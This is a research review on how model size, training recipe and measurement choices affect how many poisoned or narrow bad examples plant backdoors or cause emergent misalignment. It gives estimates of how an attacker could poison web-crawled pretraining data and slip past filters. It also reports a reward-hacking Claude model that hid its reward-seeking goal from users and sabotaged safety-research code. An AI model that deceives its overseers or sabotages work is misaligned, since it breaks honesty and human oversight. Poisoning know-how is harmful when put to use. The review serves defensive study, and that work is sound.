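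In another test, they split a fine-tuning run into three parts and saved a copy of the model after each. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by less than 0.001. There was no sign that this advantage depended on model size, since it was larger for Llama 2 13B than for Llama 2 7B in only four of the nine matched pairs of comparisons.

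What elasticity predicts about repair depends on which earlier state the model returns to. The corrupted GPT-4o was trained in three stages: pretraining, a large amount of assistant training, and 6,000 examples of insecure code. The last stage is the smallest, so elasticity suggests that its effects should be undone first, and faster in larger models. That would fit both the quick repair of GPT-4o and the finding that GPT-4.1 recovered better than its mini version. A raw model with no assistant training, though, would not become well behaved by returning to its earlier state. Ji and colleagues did not test corrupted models, so applying the theory to repair is untested.

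Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, later applied the idea to individual examples. They fine-tuned aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples from the public Dolly set, chosen by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example pushes the weights to change. After fine-tuning on the 3,000 highest-gradient examples, attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random examples, 5.8% for examples near the middle of the gradient range and 2.1% before fine-tuning. The high-gradient examples also moved the model closest to its pretrained version. They tended to be tasks with very short answers, unlike an assistant's usual wordy responses.

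The same number of harmless examples thus did three times as much damage when chosen one way as when chosen another. Good examples may differ as much in how well they repair a model. If so, the figure of 120 examples depends as much on which examples were chosen as on the model. Bach and colleagues used three models between 4B and 8B parameters from two developers, too narrow a range to show whether model size matters.

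### Repairs that hold only in some contexts

The repair counts so far depend on tests that don't resemble the data that corrupted the models. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation, with answers written by GPT-4.1. The repaired models could look fully aligned on the standard questions. But even after 10,000 good examples, they were still misaligned when the prompt contained cues from the insecure-code training, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

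Ten thousand examples is about 70 times the 140 that seemed to repair GPT-4o in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used the same model, the same kind of insecure code and the same batch size. Evidently, repairing the model's answers to questions with a code cue takes far more examples than repairing its answers to the standard questions. With this kind of good data, it takes more than 10,000, if any number is enough.

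The good data had taught the models to behave well in conversation but left the link between code and misalignment largely in place. The result was close to a backdoor triggered by text that looks like the original data. Similarly, Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen a planted backdoor by teaching the model when not to show the trait.

The same thing happened when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good and bad data instead of training on them in turn. On the standard questions, with up to 90% insecure code in the mix, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The table shows the results when a system prompt told the models to answer inside a Python template.

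| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, code-style prompt | GPT-4.1, code-style prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Diluting the bad data from 90% to 20% of the mix barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment, and some remained with only 5% insecure code. At that same share, Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise while their test still measured no misalignment. The feature may have reflected misalignment that the test questions could not bring out. The effect also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, the 671B open model.

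Results on individual questions did not always follow the average. When asked what one thing it would wish for, GPT-4o gave the most misaligned answers at an intermediate share of insecure code and fewer at a higher share. The team trained six models at three of the shares to check that this wasn't chance. A threshold count relies on the trait increasing with the amount of bad data, which isn't true for some individual questions.

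The cue can be unrelated to format. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on TruthfulQA did not fall, so that benchmark would not have revealed the problem either.

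Dubiński and colleagues still consider these repairs worth doing. The repairs often remove misalignment from ordinary use, and they lower its rate even when the cue is present. But the good examples were general conversation and contained no code. Adding secure code would put the cue itself into the corrective data. Wang and colleagues found that secure code did more than health advice to stop GPT-4o from writing insecure code, which suggests that including the cue would repair more of the damage. However, a developer who had found only the symptoms, and not the data that corrupted the model, would not know which cues to include, no matter how many good examples they had.

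## What else differs when models of different sizes are compared

A large model and a small one usually differ in more than size. Researchers may train them at different learning rates, or attach adapters that cover different shares of their weights. They may also rent one from a company that discloses neither the model's size nor its training method. Any of these differences can change the number of examples a model needs. If a difference varies with size, its effect becomes part of the exponent a in P^a × C^b and looks like an effect of size.

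A difference that is the same at every size distorts the comparison less than one that varies with size. If a strict judge doubles the threshold count of every model, all the points on a plot of log count against log size move up by the same distance, and the slope a does not change. But when models are compared at a single dose, a strict judge can push the small models' rates to zero and leave a visible effect only in the large ones.

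### The training recipe

The learning rate has a large effect on threshold counts. The German-answer backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples for 80% success at a learning-rate multiplier of 16, and 90 at a multiplier of 1. They raised the number of poisoned examples in steps of ten, so each true count could be up to ten lower, and the lower rate raised the count by a factor of four to nine. With 10,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

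If the count follows a power law in the learning rate η,

N ∝ η^(−e)

then e is between about 0.5 and 0.8 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Now suppose researchers lower the rate as models grow, so that η ∝ P^(−c). The count they measure then follows

N ∝ P^(a + e × c)

If c = 0.5, a model ten times larger trains at about a third of the rate. If e is also 0.5, the measured exponent is 0.25 too high, so a true exponent of −0.25, at which a model ten times larger needs 44% fewer examples, would look like no trend.

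Such an error could easily explain the small drift in the pretraining runs, where larger models started producing gibberish after slightly fewer poisoned documents. If pretraining responds to the learning rate as fine-tuning did, a rate two and a half times higher in the 13B model than in the 600M model would be enough to produce the drift. Whether it does is unclear. When Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia checkpoints at the original learning rates, which were higher earlier in training, the models still learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of batches. But each batch held 1,024 poisoned examples, so that test could not detect a difference of a few hundred.

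The learning rate can affect a comparison between model sizes whether researchers use one rate for every model or choose a rate for each. Bowen and colleagues used one rate for all 24 models, although a good rate usually depends on a model's width (the length of the lists of numbers that pass between its layers). Schreiber and Goldstein set a rate for each model by rules of thumb, so any trend they find partly reflects those rules. In their tests, lowering the rate alone shrank GPT-4o's alignment gap to slightly less than the average gap of the 30B Qwen base model.

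Batch size matters if Souly and colleagues are right that a backdoor depends on the number of updates that contain poison. They trained Llama in batches of 32 and GPT-3.5-turbo in batches of one. If 100 of 1,000 training examples are poisoned, one pass through the data includes 100 updates with poison at a batch size of one, but only about 30, out of about 31 in total, at a batch size of 32. A team that shrinks the batch to fit its largest model into memory would therefore make that model look easier to poison.

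The same arithmetic may mask some dilution by clean data in the Llama experiment. When those 100 examples are scattered through a set of 100,000, still in batches of 32, they land in about 98 different batches, giving three times as many poisoned updates as in the small set. The extra updates could partly offset any weakening of the backdoor by the clean data. This effect is smaller near the threshold, where 20 poisoned examples give about 15 poisoned updates in the small set and 20 in the large one.

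Short training runs favour models that learn in fewer updates. Schreiber and Goldstein trained on 5,400 examples in batches of 128, which gave 43 updates, whereas batches of four would have given 1,350. A small model that needs a few hundred updates to pick up a trait would not show it after 43, and the number of examples it needs would look infinite when it had really had too few updates. Extra epochs add updates but repeat the same examples, so they cannot replace a larger dataset.

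When LoRA's rank is fixed, larger models get proportionally smaller adapters. An adapter of rank r on a square weight matrix of width d has 2 × d × r trainable numbers, compared with d² in the matrix itself, so the ratio is 2r/d. At rank 32, that is 3.1% for a matrix 2,048 wide and 0.8% for one 8,192 wide. Schreiber and Goldstein, Bowen and colleagues, and Domingues and colleagues each kept the rank fixed across all their open models. If adapter capacity limits what a model learns, this hides some of a size effect. Capacity probably isn't the limit for emergent misalignment, because Turner and colleagues misaligned a 14B model with a single rank-1 adapter. A backdoor with a precise rule may need more capacity.

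Two papers can report the same LoRA rank (r) and alpha (α) but scale their adapters differently. LoRA multiplies the adapter's output by a constant, which is α/r in the ordinary version and α/√r in the "rank-stabilised" version that Domingues and colleagues used. With r = 32 and α = 64, the constant is 2 in the ordinary version and 11.3 in the rank-stabilised one, more than five times as large.

### Architecture

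Schreiber and Goldstein count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, reasoning that the full set may influence what emerges in fine-tuning. One could equally count only the parameters used on each token. The developers report these as about 37B for DeepSeek-V3.1, 22B for Qwen3-235B, 5B for GPT-OSS-120B, 4B for GPT-OSS-20B and 3B for Qwen3-30B.

Across the 12 open models, with the two seeds averaged, the insecure-code gap has a correlation of 0.74 with the logarithm of total parameters but 0.58 with the logarithm of active parameters. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.58 is barely statistically significant. The two 70B Llama models have the most active parameters in the set, and one of them had no gap on average.

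Reanalysis cannot fully separate size from architecture, because every open model above 70B in the set is a mixture of experts. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Rim and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found such models less vulnerable to safety damage from fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein reply that this holds at small scale, but that size seems to matter more than architecture in the largest models. An adapter on one expert may also get less training, since it learns only from the tokens the model sends to that expert.

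Qwen3.8-27B shows how architecture can make a model wrongly appear resistant to change. It is the EMERGE model that hardly changed under any narrow dataset, and Domingues and colleagues report that its adapters had converged and were active during testing. However, only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention to relate the words of a text to one another. The other 48 use a different mechanism, called a state-space layer. LoRA training changed the attention weights in the 16 layers and the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, in all 64. It did not change the state-space parts, so in three-quarters of the layers it could not directly alter how the model combines information across the text.

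If that explains the result, the model scored near zero because LoRA works poorly with its design, and the score would be misleading as evidence that a 27B model is far more robust than an 8B one.

### What happened to the model before

Models also differ in their earlier training. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison includes four pretrained models both as raw text predictors and after training as assistants, counting Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the assistant version of the Llama 3.1 base that Meta built it on. The table gives their average gaps on insecure code.

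| Pretrained model | Raw version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.07 (one seed) | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Llama 70B | 1.53 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671B | 1.82 | 3.74 |

The two versions in each row are the same size, yet their gaps differ by as much as 1.9 points, in either direction. A straight line fitted to the gaps of all 13 models rises by about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. On that line, a 30-fold change in size makes as much difference as assistant training made to DeepSeek-V3.1.

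Models of different sizes can also differ in release date. The two newest models in EMERGE had the lowest susceptibility, although the rest do not follow a clear order by date. Domingues and colleagues took their 3,202 test items from published benchmarks and cannot rule out that some of the items were in the models' pretraining data, which is more likely for newer models. If the large models in a sample are also the newer ones, the effects of better safety training and of exposure to the test questions could both be mistaken for an effect of size.

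Starting behaviour affects the threshold count directly. Before fine-tuning, the EMERGE models gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the deception items. If the chosen level is 50%, some of these models have a threshold count of zero, which reflects their assistant training and not the effect of the narrow data. Setting the level as a rise above each model's starting rate avoids this, but a model that starts at 70% still has less room to rise.

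Even basic facts about closed models, such as their size, are guesses. GPT-4o is estimated to have 200B parameters, but the correlation between size and gap across the 13 models changes little if that estimate is wrong. With size on a logarithmic scale, the correlation is 0.75 at 200B, 0.69 if GPT-4o has 50B parameters, and 0.78 if it has a trillion.

The undisclosed training method is the more serious gap. Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and with 100 its success rate fell below 30%. They point out that OpenAI's service very likely uses a method such as LoRA, which would have stored the backdoor in relatively few weights. The result therefore doesn't show that large models are easy to repair, and a smaller open model with all its weights fine-tuned is not a fair comparison.

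### How researchers measure the trait

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, including emergent misalignment, often claims more than its evidence supports. They rescored existing model answers with different judges and varied whether an answer exactly on the cut-off counted as misaligned. Depending on these choices, the misalignment rate for the same answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Under the dose-response formula used earlier for emergent misalignment, that range corresponds to a 3.9-fold difference in the number of examples if the curve is gentle (h = 1) and a 1.4-fold difference if it is steep (h = 4).

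Schreiber and Goldstein checked their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having GPT-4.1-mini score the same 100 completions. The two judges' scores differed by 2.27 points on average on the ten-point scale. GPT-4.1-mini gave a score of 0 or 10 to 81% of completions, compared with 39% for Claude Haiku. In this small sample, which they chose to cover the whole range of scores, the difference between completions from insecure-code and secure-code models was 1.04 points by one judge and 0.54 by the other. A judge's harshness would change the slope of a size trend only if it depended on something that changes with model size. It might depend on fluency, because larger models write better and their harmful answers may look more deliberate.

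The choice of questions makes an even bigger difference. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein measured a gap between the secure-code and insecure-code versions of 23.1 percentage points on a deception test, 11.7 on the original eight questions, 6.5 on a longer list of 48, and 1.0 on a test of refusing harmful requests. Within the original eight, the gap was 32.1 points when the model was asked for its wish and 2.1 when a user complained about her husband. Their GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions 7.5% of the time, while Betley and colleagues found 20%. That difference between two versions of one experiment is as large as many that researchers have attributed to model size.

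Domingues and colleagues found that the eight questions sometimes missed a change altogether, as with insecure code, described earlier. For a dataset of wrong mathematics, the average rate on the eight questions was zero even though deception rose by 0.31 on EMERGE's own scale. The eight questions and the full benchmark ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders. If large models tend to express misalignment as hostility to humans and small ones as flattery or invented facts, as the two Qwen3 models partly did, then a few questions about ruling the world will show a size trend that a broader test would not.

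The coherence filter seems to discard more answers from small models. After fine-tuning, the share of coherent answers fell by 14 to 27 points in the four EMERGE models of 14B or less. It fell by 13 points or less in the four larger ones, though two of those hardly changed in any respect. The difference in filtering could bias the measured rate of misalignment up or down. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are misaligned and the filter removes 25 (invented figures). If 15 of the removed answers are misaligned, the measured rate is 5 out of 75, or 7%. If none are, it is 20 out of 75, or 27%.

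A related problem is that fine-tuning can damage a model even when the data is harmless. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but odd datasets. Of the model's coherent responses, 5.9% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological answers. With a 5% threshold, only the aesthetic dataset would count as causing emergent misalignment in this model. Larger models would seem more resistant if fine-tuning damages them less, and more susceptible if it disturbs their safety training more easily.

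Fine-tuning can also greatly reduce a model's abilities. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, its score on easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%. When the training set included 100 poisoned examples, the score fell only to 75%. They attribute part of the drop to the model no longer giving the letter of the answer it chose. A judge who sees a wrong and dangerous answer from such a model can't easily tell whether it comes from bad character or lost skill.

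Control models, trained on good answers to the same prompts, reveal much of this, but their quality varies. Domingues and colleagues note that the secure-code dataset usually used as the control for insecure code shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with the insecure-code dataset, so the two differ in their questions as well as their answers. Control models can also become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 22% of the time in one test without any special prompting. Someone who measured only the insecure-code version would have attributed all of that to the bad code.

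### Thirteen models and a correlation of 0.67

The best-known evidence that larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment is Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation of 0.67 across 13 models. A correlation from so few models is imprecise, and the usual way to say how imprecise is Fisher's transformation, which turns r into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

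For r = 0.67, this is ½ × ln(1.67/0.33), or 0.811. The standard error of z depends only on the number of models, n:

1/√(n − 3) = 1/√10 = 0.316

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.191 to 1.431. Converting both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) gives a correlation between 0.19 and 0.89, so size could account for anywhere from 4% to 80% of the variation between models.

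This interval assumes 13 independent models, but counting each of the four pairs in the table above once leaves nine separate pretraining runs. With n = 9, the same formula gives a wider interval, from 0.01 to 0.92.

The trend also depends on the few models above 200B. Without them, the correlation is about 0.3, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.80. Schreiber and Goldstein say the sample is too small for firm causal claims. Their medical-advice runs give stronger evidence, with a correlation of 0.90 across 12 models and an interval from 0.67 to 0.97. But the shared base models and the overlap between medical advice and the test questions affect that correlation too.

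Dickson's opposite result, a correlation of −0.63 with a p-value of 0.07, implies about nine models and an interval from −0.91 to 0.06. This does not overlap with the other study's interval of 0.19 to 0.89, so chance in the choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. The two studies also tested the models differently and covered different sizes, up to 32B in one and up to 671B in the other.

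These intervals do not include random variation between training runs. For the 11 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained with both seeds, changing only the seed moved the gap by 0.62 points on average, and five of those models had an average gap smaller than that. Domingues and colleagues used a single seed, and their error bars reflect only the choice of test items. The error bars for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B do not overlap, but the difference between the two models might disappear with a second seed.

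### An experiment that would measure the count

A cleaner experiment would start with a single family of models. This removes most differences in developer and data, though not all, because the smaller models may have been trained on more text per parameter. Qwen3, for example, has dense (not mixture-of-experts) models with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B parameters, a 53-fold range.

Researchers would then choose the learning rate separately for each size so that every model learns the narrow task equally well. They should measure learning by the loss on held-out examples of the task rather than by success at it, because GPT-4o kept nearly all its skill at writing insecure code when a lower learning rate removed most of its misalignment. Misalignment mostly rises as the loss falls, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues note that claims about which data cause more misalignment often overlook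 the learning rate. Researchers would also keep the batch size fixed and either increase the LoRA rank with model width or train all the weights.

If larger models need fewer examples simply because they learn faster, tuning the learning rate to match the models removes an advantage that a developer or an attacker would see in practice. The matched runs test whether larger models generalise more from the same amount of learning. Measuring how many examples each size needs in practice would take a second set of runs that uses the same ordinary training recipe for every size.

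Each model would train on eight doses of different bad examples, doubling from 125 to 16,000, with a fresh run for each dose and five seeds per dose. Each run would have a control trained on the same prompts with good answers. Six model sizes would require 480 runs, including controls. The team would fix the questions, judges and cut-offs before seeing any results and count incoherent answers as a separate outcome. A backdoor version would hold the total number of examples constant and vary only how many are poisoned.

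For each size, the researchers would fit a curve to the rise above the control and read off the threshold count at a stated level, say ten percentage points. They would then fit a line through the six counts:

ln N = constant + a × ln P

A slope of zero means that size makes no difference, and a slope of −0.3 means that a model ten times larger needs half as many examples. The standard error of the slope is the error in each ln N divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of ln P from its mean. For these six sizes, that square root is 3.2. If each count is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the standard error is 0.125, and a slope of −0.25 would be barely distinguishable from zero. Detecting a slope of −0.1 would require measuring each count to within about 20%.

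Some small models might never reach the chosen level. Leaving them out would make a real downward slope look flatter, because they need the most examples. The fit should treat each of them as needing more than 16,000 examples. Testing a second family, preferably Gemma, where earlier teams found little or no trend, would show whether the slope comes from model size or is specific to Qwen.

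## What the measured counts imply for frontier models

The largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored in pretraining has 13B parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, train on far more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of their training sets, but DeepSeek reports training DeepSeek-V3, from which it developed the V3.1 model discussed earlier, on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same up to that scale, an attacker would need to write no more text than for the 13B model and could hide it among 57 times as much training data.

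### The same 250 documents in 14.8 trillion tokens

The 250 documents in the pretraining experiments totaled 420,000 tokens. In a training set the size of DeepSeek-V3's, they would make up about one token in 35 million.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600M model's training data. If an attack needed that percentage at every model size, rather than a fixed count, an attack on a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 308,000 documents. At the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planting text on web pages, an attacker would need about 240 million attempts, compared with 190,000 under a fixed count.

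The estimate multiplies three shares. About 3.4% of the sampled web pages had a comment section, text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the quality filters. None of these shares depends on how much text a developer collects, so doubling the crawl gives an attacker twice as many places to post comments without changing the number of attempts needed.

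The estimate of 190,000 attempts may be too low. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents in the backdoor experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If success depends on the total number of poisoned tokens rather than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments and 6.5 million attempts. Graf and colleagues also simulated the comments instead of posting them, so they did not measure how many a website's protections would block.

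Even if an attack needed a fixed percentage of the training data, that would not be much protection against some attackers. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens. That is about 8 billion tokens, which would be 0.05% of a 14.8-trillion-token corpus, well above the 0.0035% that worked in the 600M model.

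Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models scale up, because attackers have more opportunities to insert poisoned examples while the number they need stays nearly constant. They ran the study with help from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and they call for more research on defences. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by many governments, also treats the result as evidence against the idea that larger datasets dilute poison, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats.

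### From a 13B model to a frontier model

Concluding that a few hundred documents would be enough for a frontier model requires assuming that the result holds at much larger sizes and in different architectures, for more complex behaviours, and after full post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant). The evidence for these assumptions gets weaker in that order.

The pretraining runs constrain a + b, the combined exponent for model size and clean data, to within about 0.3 of zero. DeepSeek-V3 has 671B parameters, 52 times as many as the largest model tested. If the count rose at the fastest rate consistent with the runs, it would grow by a factor of 52^0.3, or about 3.3, from 250 documents to about 820, which is still less than 0.00001% of the training data. The runs are also consistent with a falling count.

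That calculation assumes about 20 tokens per parameter, as in the main runs. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, trained on 22 tokens per parameter counting all 671B parameters, but 400 counting only the 37B active on each token. Every model that Souly and colleagues pretrained from scratch was dense, so their runs don't show which ratio matters.

If the relevant size is the number of active parameters, the model is 2.8 times larger than the 13B one but has 57 times the clean data, so the effects of size and data no longer cancel. With a = −0.2 and b = 0.2, the count would rise 1.8-fold, to about 460 documents. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, which the training curves make unlikely, it would rise 4.5-fold, to about 1,100. These counts are all far below the 308,000 documents that a percentage rule would require, so the order of magnitude seems fairly safe for a behaviour as simple as producing gibberish.

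Support for other behaviours is mixed. The company bias that Graf and colleagues planted needs no trigger, but before assistant training it also seems to follow the number of poisoned tokens. At a poison rate of 0.01%, their 65M model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points. At a rate of 0.001%, their 709M model trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens, with eleven times as much clean text as the 65M model, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. With the rate fixed at 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the 65M model to 11.2 in the 1.3B model, which trained on twenty times as many poisoned tokens. The nearly equal bias across sizes at a rate of 0.1% therefore probably reflects a ceiling on the effect.

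Hu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They planted an agent backdoor in pretraining, and with a rare trigger it was still weak after 50,000 documents. Their largest model had 4B parameters, so a larger one might need fewer documents.

The last step, survival through post-training, has the least support. Training on 2,000 reversing examples nearly removed the German backdoor from Pythia, whether or not Souly and colleagues had first trained the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

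Those 2,000 examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. Standard safety training also directly opposes a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because it teaches the model to refuse them. That may be why compliance was the only one of Zhang and colleagues' four behaviours that did not persist. Developers don't routinely train models not to run a particular program when a certain file path appears, so backdoors of that kind may be the most likely to survive. Larger models retained planted behaviour better than smaller ones in some experiments and worse in others.

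Even good evidence for each step of an attack would not show that the whole attack works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* applies this rule to a scenario in which a hidden backdoor makes many agents destroy data at once. Experiments have demonstrated each component separately, but the success rates might change when an attacker combines them. The analysis found no public case of the complete attack in evidence up to 5 August 2026. It therefore treats the scenario as technically credible without predicting that it will happen.

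### Finding a few hundred documents

If poison makes up a certain percentage of the data, a developer can look for it by sampling. If 0.1% of documents were poisoned, a random sample of 3,000 would contain at least one 95% of the time. Sampling is unlikely to work if the number of poisoned documents stays fixed as the dataset grows. At about 1,000 tokens per document, 14.8 trillion tokens is roughly 15 billion documents. A random sample of a million would have less than a 2% chance of including any of 250 poisoned ones, and a 50% chance would require a sample of about 41 million. Reviewers would also have to recognise the poisoned document.

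A filter that checks every document has an easier task. In the pretraining runs, 100 poisoned documents did not reliably plant the backdoor, so the filter has to leave no more than about 100. The share it must catch depends on how many the attacker gets into the crawl, not on the size of the corpus. It must catch 60% if there are 250 and 99% if there are 10,000.

Developers can also tolerate many false alarms from the filter. Wrongly discarding 0.1% of the good documents would remove 15 million, but developers already throw away much more than that for quality reasons. However, attackers can adapt. Graf and colleagues note that developers of open models publish their filters, which lets an attacker test text against them beforehand.

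Discarding unusual documents does have a cost. In a simplified regression model that Halder and colleagues could solve exactly, rare extreme examples carry useful information. They limit the influence of any single example to a level τ. A low limit loses information from rare clean examples, and the resulting error shrinks as τ^(−β) when the limit rises. A high limit lets poison pull harder, by an amount proportional to ε × τ^γ, where ε is the poison fraction. The two errors balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the remaining damage to the model's predictions then grows as

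ε^(2β/(β+γ))

When β and γ are equal, the exponent is 1, so halving the poison halves the damage. In a model without such extreme examples, the exponent would be 2, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. But removing half of 1,000 backdoor documents would not reliably help, because 500 was more than enough to install the backdoor at every model size that Souly and colleagues tested.

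Checking where a text came from might work better than judging its content, but parts of a page need to be checked separately, because a trusted news site can carry comments that anyone may write. Graf and colleagues point out that current filters treat each page as a whole. They suggest handling comments separately from the main text or removing them, giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find text added later. Website owners could help by requiring an account to post and limiting how often each account can post.

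Some harmful data can pass any filter that looks at one example at a time. Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI and helped discover emergent misalignment, described such a case in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. His team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as a favourite composer. Together, the facts matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the model began to identify as Hitler and express his political views. About 70 facts were enough in another version, and Evans guesses that fewer might work.

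The effect also persisted when the facts made up 3% of a dataset of ordinary training material. The facts had slightly different formatting, and the model adopted the persona only for questions in that format. That 3% is far below the 75% of bad examples that Wang and colleagues found necessary for insecure code. The formatting probably explains the difference, since it separates the Hitler data from the good data as a trigger does.

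In another experiment, Evans's team had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers associated with owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model preferred owls about 60% of the time, an effect that mostly depended on both models sharing a base model. Content filters cannot detect this because nothing in the numbers refers to owls, but provenance checks could if developers record which model generated each piece of synthetic data.

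Defences can also work after training. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for detecting a poisoned model, spotting inputs that contain a trigger, and enforcing good behaviour. These methods require access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data, which a developer has but a customer who rents the model does not.

A developer who searches for triggers directly has to find an input that nobody would otherwise type. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 is one of 8 quadrillion possibilities, too many to try. Triggers can also be dates, topics or the presence of a particular tool, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that testing a model in a chat window cannot clear it for use as an agent. Searching early may help, because the freshly poisoned Pythia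 models sometimes also responded to inputs similar to the trigger.

Researchers are also trying to use another language model, called an activation oracle, to read a model's hidden activations. According to Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him, Evans thinks these tools may be able to recognise a backdoor while it is active but will probably struggle to find an inactive one or its trigger.

Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has the advantage of moving second, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the trained model, and the developer can use methods the attacker did not foresee.

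A control outside the model can limit the harm a backdoored agent does, even if nobody has found the backdoor. If a separate system has to authorise every consequential action, the backdoor can make the agent request a deletion but not carry it out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes this as one of the few controls that would block every attack route in its scenario. It would work equally well whether the attacker needed 250 documents or 250,000, but it would not stop a model from giving bad advice.

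### Narrow training inside the laboratories

Emergent misalignment can occur without an attacker, because a developer's own training can accidentally include narrow bad behaviour. The most realistic evidence comes from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which Evans described in the 80,000 Hours interview. They trained a Claude model using something close to Anthropic's standard reinforcement learning on coding tasks, but the model could score highly on some tasks by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviour unrelated to coding.

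When a user asked this model about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that the user would not like this, then claimed to want only to be helpful. When the researchers had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Evans adds that a weaker model could hardly do this, since it can't help much with code.

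In such a run, the dose is the number of times the model cheats successfully. Nobody chooses that number in advance, and it can grow as the model gets better at finding flaws. A more capable model might therefore receive a larger dose from the same tasks and so become misaligned more often, even if its threshold were no lower.

Evans gives a second example from Anthropic. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which answer harmful requests, to measure dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that some of its helpful-only models had become somewhat misaligned, which it had not intended. It did not release them, but its staff were using them in developing other models.

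In the interview, Evans says that the relation between a model's strength and emergent misalignment is not well understood. He says that bigger models clearly don't avoid the problem and can do more damage when it occurs, but the only clear difference he describes between stronger and weaker models is for insecure code. Qureshi's summary of the interview is less cautious and says that "stronger models are more vulnerable" to emergent misalignment than weaker ones.

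In an earlier talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) described models that were trained to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared, and that were misaligned only with the trigger. Much of the training data for such models can be clean, so this version of emergent misalignment might follow the count rule for backdoors. If so, a large amount of clean data would give little protection against it.

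The misalignment rate that matters for a widely used model is also much lower than the rates in most experiments. Evans notes that if a billion people use a chatbot every month, a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behaviour affects a great many of them. GPT-4o reached 20% on the selected questions after 6,000 examples of insecure code. Under the dose-response formula used earlier, it would reach 0.1% after about 24 examples if the curve is gentle (h = 1) and about 1,500 if it is steep (h = 4). Both figures are extrapolations, and a rate this low is hard to distinguish from the original model's occasional bad answers. But developers can learn little about how much bad data they can tolerate from the number of examples needed to reach 20%.

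### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training, can limit this spread. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) reports that one general instruction, which told the model it was malicious and evil, almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The method needs no extra data or access to the model's internals, and it gave some protection against backdoors.

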